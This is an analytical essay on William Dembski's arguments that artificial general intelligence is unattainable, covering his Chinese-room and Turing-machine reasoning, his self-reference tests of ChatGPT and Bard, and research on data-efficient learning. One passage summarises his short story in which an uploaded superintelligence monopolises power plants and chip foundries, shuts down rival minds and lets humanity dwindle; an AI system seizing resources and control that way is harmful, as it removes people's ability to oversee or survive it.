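# William Dembski's Mind Matters essays against artificial general intelligence

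## Who is William Dembski, and why does he call AGI an idol?

William Dembski is an American mathematician and philosopher who became known for defending intelligent design, the view that some features of life show detectable signs of an intelligent cause. Mainstream biology rejects that view. Since the late 1990s he has also written against what is now called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a computing machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability. He believes that nobody will ever build one, that the people trying to build it have made it an idol, and that the idol does damage whether or not they succeed.

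Dembski has doctorates in philosophy from the University of Illinois at Chicago and in mathematics from the University of Chicago (1988), and a divinity degree from Princeton Theological Seminary (1996), according to the ID the Future podcast episode *Can AI Accurately Portray Intelligent Design?* He is a founding fellow of the Center for Science and Culture at the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that is the main organization promoting intelligent design. He announced his retirement from the movement and gave up his fellowship in 2016, but returned in 2021.

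Dembski has published most of his writing on AI at Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence. The Walter Bradley Center, a Discovery Institute project led by the engineer Robert J. Marks, publishes the site. In a report on its work in 2022, carried on Mind Matters' *William Dembski* page, the Center begins by declaring that humans are unique and that the machines they invent will never replace them.

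### The essays in order

Dembski's first contribution to the Center's work was a speech that Marks read out at its launch on 11 July 2018 because Dembski could not attend. Dembski had formally left intelligent design at the time, so his break with the Institute was never complete. He then wrote an article on self-driving cars. In 2021 he wrote seven posts on *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a programmer with philosophical training. One explained why computers will probably never manage abductive inference, which is reasoning from evidence to the hypothesis that best explains it. In May 2023 he wrote two posts about tripping up the chatbots ChatGPT and Google Bard with self-referential sentences. His author page, Mind Matters' *William A. Dembski*, shows that he wrote all of these pieces for the site or the Center. IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026) also lists a technical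 journal article on AGI by Samuel Haug, Marks and Dembski, published in May 2022.

From 2024, however, Mind Matters mostly drew on work he had already published elsewhere. His fullest statement, *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, is an essay on his own website. Evolution News, another Discovery Institute outlet, serialised it in January and February 2024, while Mind Matters ran highlights in *William Dembski* (2024) and other posts. The version on his site is dated 19 April 2024 and cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 29 March, so he kept revising it after the serialisation ended.

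Dembski first published the later pieces in his Substack newsletter. According to its archive, a long attack on Google appeared on 8 May 2025 and an essay on AI in education on 4 October. Mind Matters ran both in instalments. In January 2026 it reprinted *Anti-AI Absolutism* (2026), followed by a short story in March and *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity* (2026), on his principle of conservation of information, in April. Dembski does not object to using AI tools, and he used AI to develop another story from that spring, a comic one about basketball, according to a note published with it.

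### How strong a claim?

Dembski's definition of AGI requires *all* human cognitive ability, so a machine that outdid every living mathematician but could not follow a joke would not qualify. His claims about the prospects of achieving AGI vary from text to text, and different evidence would count against each version.

Dembski gave the mildest version of his argument in 2021, in his first post on Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. He stressed that Larson does not call AGI impossible. Larson argued that nobody has grounds for thinking it inevitable, since research succeeds only on narrow problems and no one has good ideas about the rest. Dembski called this case devastating, but it rests on the evidence available at the time, and later evidence can weaken it.

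By 2024 Dembski was making a much stronger claim, that there are "sound reasons to think that AGI is inherently unattainable". He argued that the human mind is not a mechanical device and that AI can never bootstrap itself to full human functioning. He conceded that physics does not support his case, since a thinking machine, unlike faster-than-light travel, breaks no known law. He therefore needs an argument about what any machine, however good, must lack. A string of impressive products would not directly refute such a claim, nor would a string of disappointing ones support it.

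Dembski says, almost in passing, that AGI will stay an elusive goal "if not a practical impossibility". This follows from an argument he first heard in 1998, at the Telecosm conference at Lake Tahoe, where he moderated a discussion with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil was previewing his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Dembski recalls at Mind Matters that he responded to the discussion with a paper for the magazine *First Things*. Kurzweil argued that Moore's law, the observed doubling of computing power every couple of years, would lead to machines powerful enough to simulate a brain, and then to machines that surpass brains. He expected people to eventually copy themselves into computers to keep up. Three critics replied, John Searle, Thomas Ray and Michael Denton, and Denton impressed Dembski most. Searle, a philosopher, presented his Chinese room, in which a person follows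 rules to answer in Chinese without understanding any.

Denton argued that living things do what no machine does. They copy themselves, they develop from an egg into a body, and some can regrow a whole body from a fragment. Dembski adds that no computer we know of or can envision could simulate even a single neuron.

This is a strange basis for a claim about cognition, since a newt's ability to regrow a leg is not a sign of intelligence. The point about neurons is more relevant to Kurzweil, who wanted to reach machine intelligence by simulating brains, and it would be a serious obstacle to uploading anyone's mind. But it doesn't prevent a machine from reaching the same performance another way. Dembski himself mentions chess programs, which beat every grandmaster without simulating neurons.

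Dembski's definition of AGI also shifts during the essay. Early on, he treats consciousness, emotion and sensation as going beyond the human functioning that AI will fail to reach. By the end of the discussion of Denton, AGI must match humans "in every respect", and so must be conscious. A machine could be tested against the first standard, but under the second, Dembski could deny that a machine was AGI even if it passed every possible test of cognitive ability.

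### The idol

For Dembski, an idol is a lesser thing that people are expected to revere in place of a greater one. He considers humans greater than technology because they make it, so revering AGI above its makers reverses the natural order. He takes his account of the idolater's psychology from the book of Isaiah, where a craftsman fells a tree, burns part of it to cook his dinner, carves the rest into a god, and cannot see that he is bowing to something he made.

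Dembski thinks the Tower of Babel is the nearest biblical parallel to AGI. Its builders meant to reach heaven and should have seen that there would always be farther to climb. God confused their speech rather than knocking the tower down, and they stopped building. Dembski expects AGI to fail in a similar way, because of its builders' hubris.

Dembski calls Kurzweil and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "high priests" of AGI. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and announced *The Singularity Is Nearer* for 2024, which reminds Dembski of the man whose sandwich board reads that the world ends today. Altman has spoken of a "magic intelligence in the sky". Dembski says both men stand to gain from the cult, since the mere promise of AGI puts them at the top of society.

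Some of this is fair. Talk about AGI is religious at times, and people who raise money on a promise have a motive to keep promising. But none of this bears on whether AGI is possible. Dembski comes close to saying so himself when he writes that an idol's power lies in the faith that it is attainable, not in whether it is. His charge of idolatry could be entirely right about Kurzweil and Altman whether or not AGI is possible. He does ask what would become of the idol if AGI arrived. He answers by comparing the situation to a cult that worships superior aliens before any have landed, and sets the possibility aside for lack of evidence.

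One part of the charge does look like an argument about possibility, namely the principle that a created thing cannot exceed its creator in its "order of being". Dembski knows of three cases where people say it has happened or will: Satan's rebellion, Darwinian evolution and AGI. The middle one is the trouble. Biologists hold that unguided processes did produce minds from mindless matter, so a reader who accepts evolution already has a counterexample. The principle will persuade mainly those who share Dembski's view of intelligent design. (He has softened the charge since, writing in *Anti-AI Absolutism* that AI can be an idol "but doesn't have to be".)

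Supporters of AGI can turn the accusation of pride around and say that the proud people are those who cannot bear the thought of a machine surpassing them. Dembski replies that humility is not humiliation. He says true humility means seeing one's place in the order of being correctly, and that people who rank themselves below machines have got it wrong. His definition of humility seems fine, but his reply assumes the ranking that the other side disputes. If a machine *could* surpass us in every way, seeing our place correctly would mean admitting it. The accusation of pride is no better as an argument, whichever side makes it, because people can be vain and still be right.

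Dembski also predicts that AI will never become AGI, but that people will use AI to make it seem that AGI has arrived, while humans control it behind the scenes like the Wizard of Oz. His example is a computer-generated video of a robot playing table tennis against a top human player. The video has over 100 million views, but the match never took place.

*The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), a blog post hostile to the industry, reports that in September 2026 Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had brought in the age of AGI. They may have overstated the achievement, and by Dembski's definition they very likely did. This resembles his prediction, but he predicted a fake, with hidden people doing the work, rather than a boast about a working model. To vindicate him, someone would have to show that people were secretly doing the model's work. A deeper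 problem is that anyone who starts from the premise that AGI is impossible must treat every announcement of it as fraud or error, so the announcements cannot serve as evidence for the premise.

### Endless life on a finite machine

Dembski devotes a chapter of the essay to Kurzweil's hope of surviving as software, and objects to it on mathematical grounds. An uploaded person would be a pattern in a machine with finitely many possible states, but immortality means infinitely many changes of state. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than pigeonholes, some hole gets at least two), the machine must return to states it has already been in, so a digitally immortal person would live the same life over and over.

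He compares this to reciting words from a finite dictionary, which is not quite right, because a speaker who has to reuse words can still keep composing new sentences. The argument works if a "state" covers everything, including the whole machine, its memories and its surroundings. When a deterministic machine returns to an earlier total state, it must do what it did last time, so it repeats the same loop forever. Random input could break the loop, but a finite memory can still record only finitely many different pasts, so nobody could accumulate experience forever.

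Dembski cites the physicist Seth Lloyd to show how tight the limits are, giving figures of 10⁸¹ bit operations per second for an ideal one-litre laptop and 10²¹⁰ for the whole universe over its history, or 10²⁴⁰ counting gravity. Lloyd's papers give very different totals. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the energy of one kilogram of matter, E = mc², he gets about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, on roughly 10³¹ bits of memory. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, he finds at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits, or on 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information.

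| | Lloyd: operations | Lloyd: bits | Dembski's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-litre laptop, per second | about 10⁵⁰ | about 10³¹ | 10⁸¹ |
| Universe to date, matter only | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁹⁰ | 10²¹⁰ |
| Universe to date, with gravity | 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁴⁰ |

In every row, Dembski's figure is the product of Lloyd's two figures. That seems to be how he got it, though he refers readers to his book *The Design Inference* for the details and may be using "bit operation" in a special sense. The product is far too big as a count of operations. Lloyd's totals already cover the whole memory, because the available energy limits the total number of operations, and spreading that energy over more logic gates makes each gate run proportionally slower.

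The slip, if it is one, doesn't weaken Dembski's case. It credits Kurzweil with far more computation than physics allows, but the conclusion requires only that the amount be finite. The numbers do change how a digital life would end. A memory of just 400 bits has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that the universe can have performed so far. (Even on Dembski's largest figure, 800 bits would be enough.) The universe would therefore run out of computation before a digital person ran out of new states. Dembski reaches the same conclusion from entropy, granting that we would not even get the eternal repeat, and he settles on "digital life extension" as the honest name. *Universal Limits on Computation*, a physics paper, also finds that any computer in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating has a finite future capacity.

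I would call this the soundest argument in the essay if it were about AGI.

The pigeonhole argument applies only to endless life. A machine could exceed every human ability for a century and then shut down without violating the pigeonhole principle. Nor does the argument rule out a life that is much longer but still finite. Dembski recalls hearing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, then 74, wish for another 500 years of research. Dembski had doubts about this wish for other reasons. He thought that Minsky's creative output had lessened over the years and that most mathematicians do their best work in their twenties.

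In the March 2026 short story *Requiem for an Artificial Superintelligence*, Dembski grants everything he had denied. AGI arrives, uploading works, and a battery tycoon named Elliot Pryce becomes a superintelligence. Pryce has already bought up the world's power plants and chip foundries, and he uses them to shut down every rival mind. He lets humanity dwindle, proves theorems that nobody is left to admire, builds companions and perfect simulated pleasures, tires of them all, and switches himself off. Writing the story doesn't commit Dembski to thinking any of this is possible. Its objection to digital immortality is that a man who gets everything intelligence can take from matter may still have nothing worth living for. Unlike the essay's claim that AGI is impossible, that objection would still stand if AGI arrived.

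### Where he sees the danger

Pryce's crimes are those of an ambitious man with better hardware, which fits Dembski's view of risk. In the idol essay, Dembski mentions Elon Musk's fear that AGI could kill everyone and replies that it is somewhat less urgent because AGI does not appear imminent. He writes that the real challenge is that "we will undermatch ourselves with machines", not that machines will overmatch us. He means people hunched over phones, following the GPS without thinking and living on a universal basic income, which he calls a vision of hell.

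Dembski's step from "no AGI" to "no takeover" is weaker than he presents it. It depends on his claim that AGI is impossible, and it also assumes that only a machine with all human abilities could do large-scale harm. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. The DAO, an investment fund that ran on automatic contracts on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had no real intelligence, yet a hacker drained 3.6 million ether from it, worth about $50 million at the time. Dembski tells the story as a warning against machinery that people cannot control once it is running, a concern that applies even without AGI.

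As remedies, Dembski proposes that people choose connections with other people over connections with machines wherever they can, and that schools teach well enough to keep machines at our service. He uses chess as a model for both. Computers have been stronger than any human since the late 1990s, yet people still play one another for pleasure and have used chess programs as tutors. The world had about 80 grandmasters in 1972 and has close to 2,000 now.

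Dembski seems to have conflicting views on how much technology belongs in schools. The essay ends with praise for a Waldorf school in Silicon Valley that keeps computers out of the classroom until about the seventh grade, but by October 2025 he was proposing AI as an accent coach, a writing tutor and a teacher of counterpoint.

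## Can a machine understand what it says?

Dembski argues that computers do not know what they are saying, however well they say it. He reasons that a computer only rewrites symbols according to rules, that symbols mean nothing in themselves, and that people give them meaning when they read the output. He concludes that the computer understands nothing and that any understanding it seems to have is ours.

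The argument works well for the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitated a therapist by turning people's remarks back on them, so that "I feel blue today" came back as "So you feel blue today." In 1981 Dembski sat in on an AI course where students had to write their own ELIZA. He recalls at Mind Matters that the teacher told students to keep stock phrases, such as "I understand", for when the program had no other reply. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understood. Dembski claims that no later program does either, so he needs an argument that doesn't depend on how crude the program is.

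### The room, the tape and the doors

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. The man matches shapes according to the rulebook and passes characters back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

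In Searle's Chinese room, all the input and output is in Chinese. Dembski retells it as a story about translation, which weakens the argument slightly, because a man who translated Chinese into English could read his own output and learn what the Chinese meant.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and boxes. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

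This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, nothing inside him does. But someone who had somehow memorised such a program would have two sets of abilities that barely connected. He could talk about his childhood in English and about the story in Chinese, and the English speaker would have no idea what the Chinese answers meant. Defenders of the systems reply can call this two minds in one head, which is an odd description of an odd set-up. Asking the English speaker whether he understands Chinese doesn't settle whether something else in him does.

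Dembski also concludes that the mind is not mechanical at all, which doesn't follow even if Searle's Chinese room argument works. Searle thought that brains are machines that think. He denied only that running a program is enough for understanding, and he left open that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain might understand.

Dembski finds a simpler thought experiment, based on the Turing machine, most compelling. A Turing machine consists of a tape of squares, each holding a zero or a one, and a head that moves along it, changing squares or leaving them alone according to a fixed table of rules. It can represent any computation, so if no tape and head can understand, no program can. Dembski asks where consciousness could be in this reading and writing. He finds only syntax, and says we provide the meaning. In his view, even a computer's usefulness lies in our ability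 to interpret its bits.

That last claim is false for many computers. The chip that controls a car's anti-lock brakes helps to stop the car whether or not anybody interprets its bits. The objection that we can't find consciousness among a computer's parts also applies to brains. Leibniz, whom Dembski cites, imagined in 1714 walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and seeing only parts pushing one another. Someone walking around inside an enlarged brain would see ions crossing membranes, but no thoughts. Dembski can accept this because he doesn't believe that matter produces human thought either. But then his case against computers depends on his view of the mind, and people who think that brains produce minds have no reason to accept it.

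Dembski's most extreme case is a world with an unlimited number of doors, where an open door counts as one and a closed door as zero. As people come and go, the doors could be executing an algorithm. If a human being is a computation, then the right pattern of opening and closing could be a human being, perhaps one sharing a glass of wine with someone they love, which Dembski says seems "bonkers".

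The idea that doors could fall in love does seem absurd, but Dembski doesn't name anything that neurons have and doors lack. He reports a reaction, which probably comes from picturing far too small a system. He puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 1.76 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). If the whole network is in use, producing one word or part of a word takes roughly one multiplication per parameter. Eight billion people doing one multiplication a second would need nearly four minutes, and doors would need a great many movements for each multiplication. Few people have reliable intuitions about anything on that scale. The reaction still counts for something, since anyone who thinks doors can fall in love should explain how, and there is no agreed theory of consciousness to provide the explanation. But people who think minds are computations can know the case well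 and not share Dembski's intuition.

Michael Denton at least names some differences between organisms and machines, but of the abilities he lists, only the power of living things to reorganise themselves has much to do with cognition. Brains learn by changing their own connections, and so do artificial neural networks. Dembski adds a better point from neuroscience, that brains are active without outside stimulus and go looking for information. A chatbot waiting for a prompt does neither. However, a programmer can set a program to start on a timer and search the web, so Dembski would have to say that the program's search isn't really its own, which again raises the question of whether it has an inner life.

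### The self-reference tests

In Mind Matters' *How to Break ChatGPT* (2023), Dembski also offered what he took to be experimental evidence, arguing that the chatbot's trouble with self-reference showed it to be "just a big Chinese room". On 8 May he had given GPT-4 five sentences and asked which had a truth value and were true. The second was "The second sentence has four words." It has six, but GPT-4 called it true and missed the only true sentence, "This is the fifth sentence." Dembski later conceded that a sentence with six words does, in a generous sense, have four. A correspondent repeated the test with "exactly four words", and ChatGPT picked the question "Is this sentence true?" as the one true statement.

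Ten days later, Dembski asked Google's chatbot Bard the same question about six sentences, and it did worse, as he reported in Mind Matters' *Moving On to Breaking Google’s Bard* (2023).

| | Sentence | Words | Correct answer | Bard's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "This is the first sentence." | 5 | True | None |
| 2 | "Ignore this sentence." | 3 | No truth value (a command) | None |
| 3 | "Why are these sentences being written down?" | 7 | No truth value (a question) | None |
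| 4 | "The second sentence has exactly three words." | 7 | True | False: it has 5 |
| 5 | "The fifth sentence has at least twenty words." | 8 | False | True: it has 22 |
| 6 | A claim that all six together have fewer than twenty times twenty words | 14 | True: they have 44 | False: 36 is more than 400 |

Four of the sentences have truth values, and the first, fourth and sixth are true. Bard overlooked the first and got the other three backwards. But much of this failure has little to do with self-reference. Bard counted five words in a three-word command and treated 36 as more than 400, and it could have made either mistake about sentences that don't refer to themselves.

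Dembski diagnosed the problem as "Gödelian". In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a machine could list, leaves some true statement unprovable. Dembski takes this to mean that a formal system can't get outside itself to talk coherently about itself, whereas humans can, a power he calls self-transcendence. But Gödel's proof works by making arithmetic encode statements about its own proofs, so formal systems can refer to themselves. The theorem also has no bearing on counting words. A programmer could write a few lines of code to check every statement in the Bard puzzle, and that code would itself be a formal system.

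Dembski did spot a real weakness, though. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 200 pairs of self-referential statements. One pair begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is", and the statement is true if the last word is "is" but false if it is "sentence". Human annotators scored around 90%, GPT-4 scored in the 60s, and the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The models also did badly on matched statements about *other* sentences, which suggests that self-reference was only part of the problem, although GPT-4 seemed to do especially badly on it.

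A few months after his first tests, Dembski reported a new one in *ChatGPT Is Becoming Increasingly Impressive in Real Time*, which Mind Matters ran as *ChatGPT is Getting More Impressive*. He used seven sentences, including an opinion about Beethoven and the liar's "This sentence is false." He wrote that ChatGPT "nailed it," and he was right. The trickiest sentence says that if the third and fifth sentences swapped places, the new third sentence would be false. The fifth claims that the second and third together have fewer than three times as many words as the first, which means fewer than 12. They have 11. After the swap, the total would include the claim's own 20 words and rise to 26, making the claim false.

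ChatGPT also understood a joke about a robot pilot, and worked out that if a mouse and a whale traded sizes, the alligator would eat the whale and the mouse would eat the alligator. It still failed on number sequences. Dembski wrote that ChatGPT was getting harder and harder to break, but that consciousness remains "inherently beyond the remit of machines". He didn't withdraw his Gödelian diagnosis, though a limit imposed by a theorem would not have gone away in a few months.

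Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls their self-referential behaviour fragmentary and dependent on context. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four fairly small open models puzzles in which statements refer to one another's truth in a circle. For example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. This puzzle has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false, though it looks like a paradox. The models wrongly called such puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than near-identical puzzles without the circle.

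The control condition weakens this apparent support for Dembski. The models solved 32% of the circular puzzles, but only 18% when Bae restated them as plain logical constraints with no mention of truth. They were poor at this kind of logic in general, and circularity changed the *kind* of mistake they made.

Stronger models make strange mistakes too. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a comparison of flexible reasoning in people and models, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of trick questions right but only 30.1% of questions without a trick, because it answered them as if they had one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%, respectively. Both are large language models, so the failure can't be due to something that all such machines lack.

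*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that failures like these don't prove much on their own. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no single scale for measuring it. They expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, so even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something that looks easy. People can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. The same reasoning limits what anyone can infer from a success, including the one that impressed Dembski.

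Dembski has a further difficulty because he wanted the tests to show a lack of *understanding*. If failing a puzzle is evidence against understanding, passing it must be at least some evidence for it. He could reply that understanding was never a matter of performance, but then the failures of May 2023 were not evidence against it either. Searle's Chinese room doesn't resolve this difficulty, because the man in the room never gets an answer wrong, so a chatbot that fails the test is not a Chinese room.

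### Truth and the stolen purse

Dembski also charges that language models have "no substantive connection to truth". He holds that a statement is true when it corresponds to the world. "Allan stole Betty's purse" is true only if both people exist, Betty had a purse and Allan took it. Dembski could know this by seeing the theft, but a language model has only words. If its training text contains both testimony against Allan and claims that somebody framed him, whether the model calls him guilty depends on the data and training chosen by the company that trained it.

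Dembski has evidence that models get such things wrong. When he asked GPT-4 for 25 cases of academic misconduct since 2000, seven of the people it named were innocent or could not reasonably be accused, including one who had accused somebody else.

But jurors don't see the theft either. They weigh conflicting testimony, which Dembski says a model can't do. Yet in the months after May 2023, he had watched ChatGPT do something similar when it weighed two explanations for a run of surgical deaths and chose the sensible one. His practical advice is to verify and then trust, and he repeated it in *Bill Dembski* (2025), an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future. That is good advice, but it makes sense only for a source that is right often enough to be worth checking.

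Dembski's claim that models have contact only with text is also out of date. Many now take in images, search the web and run other software, so a model could look at footage of the theft. Searle answered this kind of reply in 1980 by saying that if the room had a camera, the man inside would just receive more symbols. That may defend the claim that the model doesn't understand what it sees, but not Dembski's claim that it has no contact with anything beyond text.

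Bae also took 128 statements of simple arithmetic, half of them false, and looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that separated the true ones from the false. In the logic puzzles without circles, the same direction ranked a true item above a false one 69–85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the circular puzzles, it did no better than chance. So the models carry a signal that tracks truth to some extent across different kinds of problem. Tracking truth in arithmetic and logic is much less than knowing who took a purse, but it is enough to make "no substantive connection" too strong a claim.

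### The dispute with Doug Smith

By January 2026 Dembski was defending language models against Doug Smith, a software developer who writes about technology and the church. Smith had attacked Dembski's proposals for AI in schools. He took Dembski's side of the argument further, arguing that language models know nothing because they can't grasp the match between words and the world. He also borrowed a dilemma from Gary Smith: if you know the answer, you don't need to ask a model, and if you don't know it, you can't trust one.

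Dembski's reply, *Anti-AI Absolutism*, grants that models don't know "deep down" what it means for snow to be white, but asks why that should matter. People look things up in a dictionary even though it doesn't know what its words mean. He writes at Mind Matters that language models' knowledge is "not metaphysical but instrumental". They can answer questions in a way that, coming from a human, would convince us that the person knew the subject. He answers the dilemma by arguing that people often recognise a right answer they couldn't have recalled, and can check the rest, especially now that models search the web and supply links. He still expects models to make things up, as ChatGPT did when it got every chapter title of Smith's book wrong.

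The dictionary is a poor comparison, because a dictionary contains only the entries its editors wrote, while a model composes answers to questions nobody has asked before. Dembski accepts that AI has overcome two problems that once seemed insurmountable, the Turing test and the Winograd schema. In the Turing test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that can be resolved only from the sentence's meaning. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy. Researchers designed such sentences to require understanding, but Dembski still denies that the machines that pass these tests understand.

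That position is consistent, but it undermines his argument against AGI. He defines AGI by cognitive ability, while his examples of the room, the tape and the doors concern inner understanding and consciousness. They count against AGI only if some cognitive ability requires understanding, and he needs to say which one. Self-reference was his best candidate, but within months he saw ChatGPT handle it.

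*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) suggests a link, listing self-awareness and embodiment among the essential ingredients of humans' most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. If machines needed the same ingredients, Dembski would have the step his argument is missing. But explaining how humans do something doesn't show that nothing else can do it another way, and the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 makes the link harder to believe.

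Dembski's own thought experiments suggest that a machine can perform well without understanding what it does. The man in the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker. Enough doors, opening and closing in the right order, can run any program a computer can, so they could play chess at grandmaster strength even if they don't understand the game.

The argument is stronger against treating chatbots as companions, which Dembski also dislikes. He objects that "there's no person at the other end of the line", and making a chatbot more capable would not answer that objection.

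## Can machine intelligence become general?

Dembski's arguments about generality are easier to test than his arguments about understanding, because they concern what machines can do. He argues that machines need far more data than people do, that each one works only in the domain its builders prepared, and that engineers sometimes hide a machine's limits by simplifying its surroundings. Until 2023 he also argued that computers could not infer the best explanation.

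### Learning from little

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to explain what they come to know, a claim he called the poverty of the stimulus. Yes/no questions are the classic example. To turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A child could just as well guess that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, which would give "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Sentences that would correct this guess are very rare in what children hear. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 0.22%, and an older count put them below 0.1%. Yet children settle on the right rule by about age five. Chomsky concluded that they are born with constraints on which grammars they will consider.

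Dembski argues that children learn language from far less data than neural networks do, whether or not Chomsky is right about inborn grammar. He calculates that a child who heard 200 words a minute for ten years, without a break even for sleep, would hear about 1.05 billion words. GPT-4 was trained on at least hundreds of billions. He adds that Tesla processes 160 billion video frames a day to teach its cars to drive, far more than a teenager needs to learn.

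He understates the gap between children's and models' exposure to language. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) puts young children's exposure at 10 to 100 million words and the training text of many current models at 1 to 10 trillion. On those figures, the models get ten thousand to a million times as much.

Since 2023 researchers have tried to close this gap in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a separate track for 10 million. A common test gives a model two sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks which it rates as more probable, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against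 nearly 90% for people. On the rare constructions that Chomsky's argument is about, a small model trained on 10 million words scored only 65%, and it hardly beat chance on questions. Most of these models were also trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once.

Researchers disagree about what this means for Chomsky. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the challenge, concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a human-like way. The test by Yang, Bisazza and colleagues also counts somewhat against him, since their models beat chance on some of his constructions without any inborn grammar. But children made better use of additional input, and building human-like biases into the models didn't reliably help with these constructions. Bazin and colleagues think the results neither refute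 nor prove his claim, which seems right to me while models score so far below humans.

Meaning is harder for these models than grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar but less well on word meaning and knowledge of the world. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. On questions about everyday physical actions, the entries scored between 36% and 41%, compared with 37.5% for guessing. (The top entry overall came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran the research itself.) The course of learning also differs, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026).

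Dembski is right that machines learn inefficiently, but he doesn't explain why that should limit what they end up able to do. A student who has to read the textbook ten times can still pass the exam, and a company has to train a model only once before running as many copies as it can afford. The comparison with children is also a bit unfair on Chomsky's own view. If children are born with much of the machinery for language, some of a network's training goes into making up for that head start, because the network begins with random settings.

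Inefficient learning would matter most where data are scarce, as with a new disease or a job that only six people have ever done, because a machine that needs a million examples is useless there. But large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that child-sized training data are too small for this ability to emerge robustly. They cite earlier work in which the parts of the network responsible appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The inefficient training therefore seems to make it possible for the models to learn new tasks quickly later.

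### A universal instrument

In 1637 René Descartes wrote that reason is "a universal instrument that can meet all contingencies", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. Dembski thinks this still describes AI, and he calls the problem domain specificity. A chess program doesn't play the video games Minecraft or Polytopia, and nobody expects Tesla's driving footage to teach a robot to ski. A programmer could combine three game-playing programs, but the result would be no closer to learning a fourth game.

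In 2021, Dembski wrote at Mind Matters that champion programs for chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* prove nothing about AGI. He borrowed a quip from the mathematician George Pólya, that if you can't solve a problem, you should find an easier one and solve that. He thought AI researchers kept doing this and then claiming progress on the hard problem. This is a good objection to the systems he had in mind at the time.

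The objection applies poorly to language models, and Dembski partly recognized this. He wrote in 2024 that they impress us because language is such a general instrument, but he still classed the use of language as one more domain. If it is a domain, it includes law, programming, tax advice and most office work, so it is hard to see what "specific" still means.

The Remote Labor Index measures this breadth better than a chess rating could. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents real paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%,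 and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%.

Dembski could reply that such a model is just an enormous kludge whose training data covers so many domains that few are left. I don't think this argument works as well as it did against the three-game program. He asks for machines that can learn skills "for which they were not explicitly programed", and nobody programmed Fable to do architecture. He also discounts AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, because a game fits neatly into a computer and has a clear winner, but neither is true of a client's brief.

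Still, the AI's work fell short on nearly three in five projects, all of which human professionals had completed. The mistakes in *The Riddle Riddle* also suggest that habits from training can make a system fail an easy task. So the index is evidence that a single system has broad and fast-growing skill, but not that it "can meet all contingencies".

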